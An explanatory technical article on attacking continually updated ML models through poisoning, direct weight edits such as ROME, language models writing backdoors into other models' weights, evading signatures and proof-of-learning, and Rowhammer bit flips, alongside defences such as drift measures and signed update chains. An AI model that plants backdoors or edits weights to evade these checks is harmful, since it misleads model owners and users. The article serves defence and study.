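# Tampering with machine learning models that keep changing: attacks through unprotected parameters and incremental learning, and ways to bound drift

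## How changed parameters move a decision boundary, and how drift is measured

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers, called parameters or weights, that a training procedure has set from examples. A small classifier may have three parameters and a large language model hundreds of billions. After training, the developer deploys the model, which computes an answer for each new input from the input and the parameters. Anyone who can change the parameters can therefore change the answers without touching the surrounding code.

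Some deployed models keep learning after release. A spam filter trains on the day's mail, or a fraud detector on last week's transactions, and each batch shifts the parameters a little. This is called incremental or continual learning, or online learning when an update follows each example or small batch. It keeps a model current without retraining from scratch, but it also makes tampering harder to recognise because the owner expects the parameters to change. The owner therefore has to measure how far the model has moved from an accepted version (the baseline) and decide whether that movement (the drift) is tolerable.

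### A classifier with three parameters

Take an alarm that reads two sensors, each giving a value between 0 and 1. It computes a score

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and sounds when the score is positive. Let w = (1, 1) and b = −1. The readings (0.4, 0.4) then score 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, and the alarm stays silent. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer switches, here the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.

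If b changes from −1 to −0.7, the same readings score +0.1 and the alarm sounds. The boundary moves to x₁ + x₂ = 0.7, and the answer changes for every input between the old and new lines and for no others. Changing b slides the line, and changing the ratio of w₁ to w₂ tilts it. A neural network chains many such scores with nonlinear steps between them, which gives a curved boundary in a space of far more dimensions, but changing its parameters moves the boundary in the same way.

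An incremental learner can reach a similar result without anyone editing its parameters directly. The perceptron rule, one of the oldest update rules, changes the parameters only when the model's answer for a new example doesn't match the label. It then moves them a small step towards the label. With a step size of 0.1, an example (0.4, 0.4) labelled "alarm" adds 0.04 to each weight and 0.1 to b. This raises the score from −0.2 to −0.068, which is still negative, so the answer stays the same. A second copy of the example raises the score to +0.064 and flips the answer. If the labels were false, somebody has moved the boundary through the learner's normal updates.

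### Two routes to the parameters

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Two of the capabilities it lists affect the parameters most directly. An attacker with *model control* can alter the parameters themselves, and one with *training data control* can insert or modify some of the training examples. NIST calls the resulting attacks model poisoning and data poisoning, respectively. "Direct tampering" is a plainer name for writing to the file or memory that holds the parameters, and using it reserves "poisoning" for attacks through data or feedback.

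To tamper with a model directly, an attacker needs write access somewhere between the training run and the running model. *Model Manipulation*, by the policy research organisation RAND, lists the usual openings: compromised suppliers, insiders, stolen credentials, misconfigured or weakly isolated systems, and tampering while a model is being built or packaged. RAND rates the difficulty as moderate and the consequences as high, partly because many developers now download models from open repositories and cannot verify where they came from.

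Poisoning needs less access, and an ordinary user may have enough to poison an incremental learner. *Development-time threats*, from the software security foundation OWASP, notes that training data normally exists only where developers work, but a continuously trained model puts part of it in the live environment, where it also needs protection. *SoK*, an early survey of the field by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), warned that online learning often gives attackers more opportunity for poisoning, since the new training points come from the system's surroundings. Vassilev and colleagues describe real incidents against a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which relied on the model continuing to update after release. They still consider poisoning hard to mount in practice, because it requires some control over training.

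The attacker may have only partial control over the data. In the alarm example, the attacker chose both the readings and the label. Often someone else supplies the label, as when antivirus tools label a file that an attacker has submitted. The attacker must then find examples that do harm even when they are labelled correctly. The two routes can also overlap. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted language model, or train it further on their own examples. NIST classifies this as model control, although the customer supplies data rather than editing the weights directly.

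### General damage and chosen errors

Attackers who change parameters have one of two goals. The first is to make the model useless by degrading its answers across the board, which NIST calls an availability attack. This tends to require extensive tampering. In an experiment by Biggio and colleagues that Papernot and colleagues review, an attacker who flipped training labels at random had to flip about 40% of them to degrade the classifier. Concentrating on points that the model classified with confidence reduced this to about 30%. Vassilev and colleagues judge that ordinary monitoring of accuracy and similar metrics will usually reveal an availability attack.

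Other attackers want to change particular decisions and leave everything else as it was, which NIST classes as an integrity violation. They may target a handful of inputs, a whole subgroup, or any input that carries a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Planted behaviour that responds to a trigger is called a backdoor. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". The attacker has every reason to keep overall performance intact, so the usual monitoring has little to detect.

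### Why a hash cannot judge a learning model

A cryptographic hash is a simple and very strong check on a frozen model. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that yields the same string under a sound modern function. The owner computes the hash of the accepted model, stores it where an attacker cannot change it, and recomputes it later. The strings differ if b has gone from −1 to −0.7, or if one digit has changed among billions of parameters. Vassilev and colleagues recommend the same procedure for training data downloaded from the web, with the provider publishing hashes and the downloader verifying them.

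A hash check shows only whether two files are identical. Hashes of nearly identical files look no more alike than hashes of unrelated ones, so a mismatch doesn't show how large a change was or what effect it had. This hardly matters for a frozen model, which should not have changed at all, but it makes the check unusable for an incremental learner, because every legitimate update breaks the match.

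The owner could record a fresh hash after each update to detect edits made to the file between updates, and signatures and update records could show who made each change. But in the alarm example, the two false labels passed through the authorised learning procedure, so the owner would have recorded the hash of the poisoned model. To judge a learning model, the owner also has to measure how much it has changed, and in what respect.

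### Three measures of drift

*Parameter distance* is the straight-line distance between two versions of a model's parameters, viewed as points in space. It equals the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each parameter. Calculating it requires access to the weights but no data.

*Disagreement*, or churn, is the share of inputs on which two versions of a model give different answers. For versions A and B and a sample of n inputs, it is the number of inputs with A(x) ≠ B(x), divided by n. Anyone who can query both versions can compute it without knowing the correct labels.

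*Performance difference* is the gap between the two versions' scores on a quality measure, usually accuracy, and calculating it requires correct labels. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey these last two measures among many others and caution that reducing each model to a single number hides differences in behaviour.

The alarm shows how far apart the three can be. Suppose that readings spread evenly over the square from 0 to 1, and that a real fault exists whenever the two readings sum to more than about 0.863. Compare the original alarm with two altered versions:

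| Change to the original | Parameter distance | Disagreement | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply w and b by 10 | 15.6 | 0% | 0 points |
| Raise b from −1 to −0.7 | 0.3 | 25.5% | 0 points |

Multiplying all three parameters by 10 turns (1, 1, −1) into (10, 10, −10), a move of 9√3, or about 15.6. Every score grows tenfold but none changes sign, so the boundary does not move. Raising b moves the parameters about one fiftieth as far, but it flips the answer for every input in the band between the old and new boundaries, which covers 25.5% of the square. Accuracy is 87.25% both before and after, because the true line splits that band into equal halves. The original alarm misses faults in one half, and the altered alarm sounds falsely in the other.

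### What parameter distance leaves out

For a linear classifier, dividing w and b by the length of w before comparing them solves the scaling problem. Without a step like this, a fixed limit on distance does little to limit how far the boundary moves. For example, after the tenfold scaling, raising b by 0.3 no longer flips the classification of (0.4, 0.4), because its score only rises from −2 to −1.7.

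Neural networks have many more parameter changes that leave their decisions the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines the strictest kind, a transformation g of the parameters θ for which f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) on every input x, so even the scores stay the same. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives two examples. The first is reordering the units within a layer while each unit keeps its own connections. The second is multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. This works for common activation functions such as ReLU, which passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero.

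Such gaps between parameter change and output change arise in ordinary training. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of networks trained on a number theory problem, 50 models with different parameters agreed on 99.2% of test predictions on average. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) followed an image classifier through training and compared how far its parameters moved with how far its outputs moved. The two distances had no consistent positive correlation, and between successive passes through the data they were negatively correlated for most of training.

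A parameter change is harder to detect when it doesn't affect the inputs the model's owner checks. Suppose the owner of the alarm tests it only on pairs of equal readings. Changing w from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1.5) leaves all of those scores unchanged, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 1 + 1. But the score for the readings (0.9, 0.3) falls from +0.2 to −0.1, so the alarm no longer goes off. The two versions disagree on a sixth of all inputs in the square, none of which are in the owner's test set.

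Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, show that real networks have a great deal of this slack. They construct large regions of parameter space in which a network's outputs on a given dataset stay constant or nearly so. In one small network, the median distance they could travel along output-preserving directions was about 300 times the distance along generic ones. Their simplest construction applies the alarm trick to a layer of a network by adding to its weights any matrix that gives zero on every signal the layer receives from the dataset. They were not studying attacks, and they made no claim about inputs outside the dataset. The network's outputs on those other inputs could still change, so zero disagreement on the dataset does not rule out disagreement elsewhere.

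### What average accuracy leaves out

Accuracy and disagreement constrain each other only loosely. Whenever two versions of a classifier give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. It also cannot be smaller than the difference between those rates. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91%. They disagree on 1% of inputs if the successor only corrects errors, but on 19% if each is right wherever the other is wrong. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) concludes more generally that churn cannot be inferred from test accuracy.

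Cancellation on this scale happens in practice without an attacker. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models before and after compression, which in most of their tests meant storing each parameter with fewer bits. Across six compression schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but under all but one scheme many answers changed, with up to 13.6% going from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Answers were most likely to change when the model had only slightly preferred its first choice to its second, the equivalent of inputs close to the alarm's boundary. Wrong answers were more often of this kind, so enough of them became correct to offset the correct answers that became wrong.

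Disagreement is therefore the more sensitive measure, but a high value does not by itself indicate an attack. An update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91% must change at least 1% of answers, and a legitimate update may change many more. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the inputs whose answers changed after an update were mostly ones on which equally good models already disagreed. If that holds for a given system, changed answers on other inputs deserve a closer look, although an attack on an input near the boundary would be harder to detect this way.

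Neither measure detects a change confined to a few inputs well. Accuracy on a test set estimates an average over the inputs a model is likely to meet, and Papernot and colleagues point out that a model can have a very high average while being badly wrong in regions where inputs rarely fall. If an attacker changes the model's answer for one input in 10,000, accuracy changes by at most 0.01 percentage points. For a model that is right 90% of the time, accuracy measured on 10,000 test examples has a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points, thirty times as large.

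Measuring disagreement avoids the cancelling, but it can reveal a change only if the sample includes an affected input. Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples are enough to estimate the average distance between two networks' outputs to within a few percent. But a random sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including an input from that one-in-10,000 group, and raising the chance to 95% takes about 30,000 examples. A backdoor may go undetected however large the sample, because a trigger that only the attacker uses may never appear in ordinary data.

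## Rewriting stored weights, and what signatures can prove

An attacker who can write to a model's file, the registry that distributes it, or the memory of the process running it can skip the learning procedure and insert parameters they have computed themselves. The hard part is finding a change that causes the chosen errors while keeping everything else close to the baseline.

### Moving a few answers by gradient descent

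In *Server-Based Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2018), Liao, Zhong and colleagues considered a customer who pays a cloud service to train and host a classifier. The attacker, either an insider at the service or an outsider who has broken in, has the training data, the algorithm and the parameters. Only the customer has the test set. The attacker wants to get a few chosen inputs, such as particular spam messages, past the classifier without visibly lowering its accuracy.

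The attack looks for new parameters that minimise

loss = −Σ log p(attacker's label | xᵢ) + α‖W_old − W_new‖²

The sum runs over the chosen inputs and shrinks as the model gives the attacker's labels more probability. The other term is the squared parameter distance from the baseline, weighted by α. The attacker runs gradient descent on this loss until every chosen input gets the wrong label. If 10,000 steps don't achieve that, the program cuts α by a tenth and continues, so the penalty on distance weakens only gradually.

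In the two-sensor alarm, even the smallest change that brings the readings (0.4, 0.4) up to the boundary adds about 0.06 to each weight and 0.15 to b. This moves the boundary from x₁ + x₂ = 1 to x₁ + x₂ = 0.8, which changes the alarm's output for 18% of all possible readings, not just the one the attacker targeted.

Liao and colleagues found that accuracy fell further as the attacker targeted more inputs. A linear spam filter trained on Enron emails lost 0.68 percentage points of accuracy on average when the attacker targeted one message, and nearly 45 points when the attacker targeted five. A small neural network for handwritten digits lost just 0.35 points for one target and 0.39 for two, even though the attack changed only its last layers. The researchers also tried poisoning, by mislabeling between one and five examples before training. The trained model misclassified all of those examples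 in at most 5% of trials, and usually in none, so write access gave the attacker far more control than mislabeling so few examples did.

### Rank-one editing

A more precise method came out of research into how language models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave a model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled the subject's name inside the network, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer (here, "Seattle"). They then restored the network's internal signals one at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. Restoring signals in the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name, had a strong effect. To test whether those layers held the fact, the researchers rewrote it there, using a technique they called rank-one model editing, or ROME.

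ROME treats one weight matrix W as a store of keys and values. The vector k that enters the matrix is the key and represents the subject. The vector that leaves it, v = Wk, is the value and carries what the model associates with that subject. The editor wants a new matrix Ŵ that returns a new value v\* for one key k\* and disturbs the other keys as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

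The columns of K and V are the existing keys and their values. This problem has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C = KKᵀ summarises which directions the existing keys point in and how often. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Λ is a column vector and (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ is a row vector, so their product has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, as required.

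To see what C does, suppose a layer has ten existing keys, nine equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1), and W returns every key unchanged. The editor wants the key (1, 1) to return (1, 2). The formula adds 0.1 and 0.9 to the two entries in the bottom row of W, which shifts the output for the common key by 0.1 and for the rare key by 0.9. If the editor ignored C and made the smallest change to W that achieves the edit, both entries would increase by 0.5, and so would the shift in each output. So ROME protects the model's behaviour on ordinary text partly by making larger changes to its behaviour on inputs that ordinary text seldom produces, which an owner's tests are also least likely to cover.

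To find k\*, Meng and colleagues averaged the layer's signal for the subject over a set of short random text openings. To find v\*, they searched for a vector that would make the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it represents the subject in general. They tested the method with 7,500 false facts on GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. After the edit, the model ranked the false answer above the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the researchers reworded the prompt.

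In tests by Meng and colleagues, editing left accuracy on unrelated facts unchanged at 24.2%. On neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was still correct, the share of prompts where the model preferred that answer fell from 78.1% to 75.4%. The researchers concluded that unrelated facts are a poor test of damage, because errors mostly spread to related subjects. Volunteers also found the edited models' writing somewhat less fluent than that of models edited by a rival method, a loss that did not show up in the automatic measures.

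Meng and colleagues presented ROME, which edits one fact at a time, as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to train them. They also warned that people could use direct editing to insert misinformation.

### Malicious edits in 2026

Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested that misuse in *EditRisk-Bench* by using ROME to insert false statements into Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. The model gave the attacker's answer to 99.1% of the relevant questions, up from 22.0% before editing. It kept its original answer to only 41.7% of the questions that the edit should not have affected. Their test is stricter than that of Meng and colleagues, who checked only which of two answers the model assigned a higher probability.

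The edits barely changed scores on standard benchmarks. After misinformation edits with ROME, the model's score on yes/no questions fell from 62.2% to 61.1%, and its score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 85.2% to 83.9%. Average accuracy can hide many individual changes, as it did for compressed models, and the benchmark questions may also have been less related to the edited facts. An owner who relied on these scores would probably have accepted the edited model.

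An attacker may no longer need a specialised editing method. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave general-purpose language models the weights of another model and a written request for a backdoor. The editing model could inspect and change the weights, but it had no examples from the task and could not run the target model or compute gradients. For the image classifiers, the trigger was a small white patch in the lower-right corner. For the news classifier, it was the word "flag" at the end of an article. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets:

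| Target model | Parameters changed | Accuracy without the trigger | Triggered inputs given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 6 (under 0.01%) | 94.99% before and after | 0.58% → 100% |
| ResNet-18, small photographs | 83,407 (0.75%) | 91.96% → 90.53% | 1.29% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, news topics | 119,300 (0.02%) | 94.79% → 94.50% | 0.94% → 100% |

Four other language models also succeeded on the digit network but failed on the news classifier. Wang and colleagues did not have complete records of the editing attempts, so their results show that such edits are possible but not how often they succeed.

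The number of changed parameters was a poor guide to the damage. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash planted the photograph backdoor by changing 29,769 parameters, about a third as many as GPT-6 Astra changed, but its edit cut ordinary accuracy to 69.47%. In the digit network, ordinary training on clean data changed about 90% of the parameters. If an incremental learner's updates are similarly broad, six altered numbers will not stand out among the legitimate changes.

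Owners who suspect an edit can try to detect or reverse it. Mao and colleagues trained a classifier that recognised ROME edits with high accuracy, but such detectors generalised poorly to editing methods they had not seen. Mao and colleagues also found parameter edits hard to undo without the original model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that an automatic edit using a clean reference model disabled the backdoor in 14 of 17 models while keeping accuracy within 5 points, whereas further training on the defender's own data left the trigger working 99% of the time. A trustworthy copy of the baseline is therefore useful even after an attack, provided that its owner can show which copy is the baseline.

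### Signing a frozen model

Model signing lets a recipient check who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a common format for these signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature file that accompanies a model and covers all its parts.

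The producer's software first hashes every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model reads. It can hash portions of very large files separately. The resulting list of hashes is the manifest. Signing the whole manifest prevents an attacker from combining genuine files from different releases, but it doesn't protect files outside the manifest. The documentation for the reference library, Sigstore's *model_signing*, shows how a user can exclude chosen files, and the library leaves out git's version-control files by default.

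The producer then signs the manifest with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An organisation can manage its own long-lived keys, but anyone who steals one can sign malicious models. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, therefore offers a "keyless" option. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that a certificate authority called Fulcio links the signer's public key to an identity, and a public log called Rekor records the signature.

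To verify the model, the recipient's software checks the signature and the signer's identity, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk, and confirms that they all match the manifest. The identity check is essential because an attacker can sign a tampered model under their own name. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for its Granite models, for example, have the user confirm that the signature belongs to a particular IBM address.

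*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises producers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It advises recipients to verify the signature after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it from disk into memory. A recipient who does this no longer has to trust the registry, since verification would fail if the model had been changed there.

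Signing doesn't help if the signer is the attacker or signs a model that someone has already altered. In Liao and colleagues' scenario, the cloud service trains the model and would normally sign it too. If an insider edits the weights before the service signs them, the tampered model will have a valid signature. CoSAI accepts that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A producer can attach signed test results, but the recipient still has to decide whether to believe the producer.

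### A signed record for every update

For an incremental learner, the owner has to sign each new version, and a series of separate signatures would not explain how one version became the next. CoSAI's guide describes "signature chaining", which links a model to the models and other components that it came from. An owner could apply the same idea to updates by signing a record with these entries:

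- the hash of the previous version
- the hash of the data batch, including its labels
- the hash of the training code, with its settings and software versions
- the random seed, from which the program generates choices such as the order of examples
- the hash of any other state carried between updates, such as running averages of past changes
- the hash of the new version
- the hash of the previous record

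The technical pieces already exist. OpenSSF's format stores its manifest as a statement in the style of in-toto, a framework for documenting software supply chains. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a list of files with their hashes and a field for claims about them, which could hold the update details. In early 2026 there was still no common standard for recording a model's history, and OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) listed how to represent model lineage as a topic under discussion.

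The chain exposes edits made between updates. It also exposes a removed or reordered update, because the link to the previous record breaks. After a poisoning attack, an investigator can use the chain to find every version that learned from a bad batch and return to the last version from before that batch.

Hashes alone still can't expose an insider who signs an edit as an ordinary update. To catch that, an auditor has to load the previous version, run the declared code with the declared batch and seed, and compare the result with the new version. If someone had raised the alarm's b from −1 to −0.7 and attached an unrelated batch to the record, rerunning the update would produce different parameters.

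To replay updates, the owner must keep the data as well as their hashes, which may conflict with privacy rules, and repeating an update takes about as much computing as the update itself. An auditor can replay only a sample of the updates, but is likely to miss a rare forgery. If one of 1,000 updates is false, replaying 50 at random misses it 95% of the time. If 20 are false, the chance of missing them all is about 35%. If each update is small, it may be better for the owner to replay them all.

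### Proof of learning and its tolerance

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) uses this kind of replay for a different purpose. It aims to let a model's owner prove that they trained it, so that a thief cannot claim it. The owner keeps the training data, saves the weights at regular intervals and lists the examples used in each interval. A verifier repeats the training from one saved copy of the weights to the next, and accepts the interval if the result is within a set distance of the second copy.

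The verifier allows some distance because honest replays can differ. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order of additions can affect the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and different hardware or software may split them differently. These differences can grow over many training steps, and even the smallest difference changes the hash.

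A tolerance leaves room for tampering. Suppose an auditor accepts a parameter distance of 0.001 per update, and an insider adds 0.001 to the alarm's b each time. Every replay passes because it starts from the previous recorded version, which already includes the earlier additions. After 300 updates b has risen by 0.3, unless the data have pulled it back, enough to change the alarm's answer on 25.5% of readings. An auditor could look for this by replaying a long run of updates without restarting from the recorded versions, but ordinary numerical differences would accumulate too. If the owner can fix the order of operations and replay on identical hardware and software, an exact match may be possible, and the auditor would then need no tolerance.

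Jia and colleagues argued from experiments that faking a proof would take as much work as training the model honestly. Other researchers soon found easier ways. In the attack of *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the forger starts from a stolen model, makes up the intermediate weights at random and adjusts the training examples so that each step seems to lead to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) objected that existing attacks were either impossible to reproduce or easy to stop by changing the verifier's settings, and introduced attacks that worked across different settings with a fraction of the work. It concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of the scheme without a better theory of how deep networks train.

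A successful forgery also makes it unclear which data a model learned from. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that two accepted histories for the same model can imply that it both did and did not train on a given example. This would make the record unreliable for an investigator trying to trace a bad answer to its source.

These forgers invented a training history after the model already existed. An owner can prevent this by adding each update record to a public log as soon as the update finishes, so that a forger can't choose convenient intermediate versions later. But an insider who controls the next batch can still craft examples that make the genuine training procedure move the weights where they want. Replaying the updates won't expose this attack, because the record contains nothing false.

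An auditor who replays the update in which two false labels moved the alarm's boundary gets exactly the recorded parameters, and finds the signatures valid and the chain intact. The hash of the batch establishes which labels the learner received, but someone still has to find out whether they were true.

### Changes after loading

All of these checks apply only to the stored model. In *Hands Off* (2026), Stojaczyk and Tinoco showed in a laboratory test that an attacker can instead change the weights in memory. Both work for Stealthium, a security company that sells software to monitor for such attacks. They ran a small language model from an ordinary file and had a malicious software library apply a ROME edit in the graphics processor's memory as the model prepared to answer questions. The model's answers changed but the file on disk did not, so checking the file again would not have revealed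 the edit. Verifying the file just before loading, as CoSAI advises, shortens the time available for tampering with it but does not protect the weights once they are in memory.

Reloading the signed file removes an edit to a frozen model's weights in memory, but an incremental learner may make the edit permanent. Its next update starts from the altered weights, and the system then saves, hashes and signs the result as the new version. A replay from the last stored version could expose the discrepancy if it exceeds the tolerance, but by then the altered model will already have been answering questions.

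## Flipping bits in a running model's memory

Stojaczyk and Tinoco's malicious library edited a loaded model by writing to the memory that held its weights. An attacker without permission to write to that memory may still be able to change the weights by exploiting Rowhammer, a physical weakness in memory chips.

A running model is stored in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), where each cell holds one bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every cell many times a second. The cells are arranged in rows, and reading a cell activates its whole row, which slightly speeds up the leakage in nearby rows. If a program activates the same row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The program accesses only its own memory, so the operating system's access controls don't stop it.

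*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites measurements in which the number of activations needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 computer memory to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Manufacturers have added a defence called Target Row Refresh, which tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that get around it.

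### What one flipped bit does

The effect of a flip depends on how the computer stores the number and which bit changes. A common format for fractional numbers uses 32 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent (a power of two) and 23 for the fraction. In this format 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹. The computer adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so −1 becomes 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of those bits gives 11111110, or 254, which stands for an exponent of 127. The number is now 1.5 × 2¹²⁷, or about 2.55 × 10³⁸. Other flips do much less:

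| Bit flipped in 0.75 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.75000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 2.55 × 10³⁸ |
| Sign bit | −0.75 |

Many deployed models save space by storing each weight as an 8-bit integer, which the software multiplies by a shared scale. In the usual format, two's complement, the first bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1. Flipping the first bit of 5 (00000101) gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. This format limits the damage because no single flip can move a weight by more than 128 steps.

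Even a modest change to a parameter can change a model's answers. If the two-sensor alarm stores b = −1 in the 32-bit format, flipping the lowest exponent bit changes b to −0.5. The alarm then sounds whenever the readings sum to more than 0.5, and its answer changes for 37.5% of all possible readings. Flipping the sign bit instead changes b to +1, and the alarm always sounds.

One flip can also plant a backdoor. Suppose the alarm has a third input, with a weight of 0.75, that is always zero in normal operation. Flipping the top exponent bit of that weight doesn't change the score in normal operation, because zero times any finite weight is zero. But even a tiny positive signal on the third input now sets off the alarm, whatever the other sensors read. BitDegree, a cryptocurrency education site, describes a similar effect in OneFlip, a 2025 attack that changes a model's behaviour with a single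 flip without lowering its overall accuracy. A limit on the size of each weight would catch this backdoor in the alarm.

### Finding the bits that matter

Most flips in a large model do little harm, so attackers have looked for ways to find the few that do. In 2019 Rakin and colleagues used gradients, which measure how quickly a model's error grows as each weight changes. Multiplying a weight's gradient by the change that a flip would cause gives a rough estimate of the damage:

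increase in error ≈ gradient × change in weight

The attacker flips the most damaging bit in a copy of the model, then recalculates which bit is now most damaging. Repeating this produces a list of bits to flip in the real model.

Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, point out that such a search requires the exact weights and some test data, and that every bit on the attacker's list has to be in a memory cell that Rowhammer can flip. The weights also can't change after the search. An incremental learner might therefore seem safer than a frozen model, since each update makes the list less accurate.

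CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, removes most of these requirements. It exploits the few small groups of numbers that models with 8-bit weights usually keep in a more precise format. In image classifiers these are often the biases, which play the same role as b in the alarm and are stored as 32-bit integers. Flipping one bit can change a 32-bit integer by up to about two billion steps, compared with 128 for an 8-bit weight. In ResNet-18, a common image classifier, one random flip among the high-precision numbers cut accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while one among the 8-bit weights had a median effect of zero.

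CoarseHammer targets these groups and can use a flip anywhere in them. The attacker must know the model's architecture to locate the groups, but doesn't need to know any parameter values. The first tests assumed ideal conditions, in which every flip landed where the attacker wanted it. They covered six small classifiers, most of them for images, and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each of the ten models fell to the accuracy of random guessing in at least 81.5% of runs, and the median successful run needed at most 24 flips.

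Further training did not protect the models. In another experiment, the victim kept fine-tuning the six classifiers for 50 passes through the data while CoarseHammer flipped up to four bits per pass. Four of the classifiers fell to random guessing in every run. The other two, which started above 94% accuracy, ended at 16.4% and 24.6% on average. Updates change the values of the high-precision numbers but not their format or how many there are, so the attacker can keep using the same targets.

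An attack may also make a model's answers much longer while leaving their accuracy largely intact. In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router picks a few of many subnetworks, or experts, to process each piece of text. They found that a small number of experts largely determine when an answer ends. Switching off fewer than four experts on average, in software, made the answers of four models about 60 times as long, and most ran to the researchers' limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers then developed a way to find the bits in the router whose flips would suppress the same experts. A customer who pays by the token would pay for the extra text. The model's owner would be more likely to notice this attack by tracking the length of answers than by testing their accuracy.

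Bit flips can also corrupt intermediate results that a model reuses. When many requests begin with the same instructions, a language model server can process that opening once, store the intermediate results and reuse them. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) used software to flip single bits in these stored results for Qwen3-8B, an open language model. Each stored number has 16 bits, and flips in 13 of those positions almost never made the answers incoherent. Answers that changed usually still read normally. In one case, "Helium" became "Oxygen". The damage showed no sign of fading over thousands of later requests. A check on the weights would miss these flips, because the weights hadn't changed. Nobody has yet shown that Rowhammer can hit a chosen block of stored results on real hardware.

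### Attacks on real hardware

Software experiments show how much harm a flipped bit could do. A physical attack also depends on where the weak memory cells are and whether the attacker can get the model's data placed in them.

Abumandour and colleagues carried out the whole CoarseHammer attack on a real server whose memory had Target Row Refresh. Their attack program had no special privileges and no copy of the model file. In the median run, it reduced the accuracy of nine of the ten models to within 0.3 percentage points of random guessing. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, normally answers 62.2% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would get 25%. The accuracy of the tenth model, the image classifier ResNet-50, fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, slightly above the 11.2% expected from guessing.

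That attack targeted the server's main memory, but large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar's GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. They used an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and switched off its error correction. They produced only eight bit flips across four sections of the memory, but a single flip was enough to reduce an image classifier's accuracy, with drops of 56% to 80% across five classifiers. The flip hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, which would turn 0.75 into 49,152.

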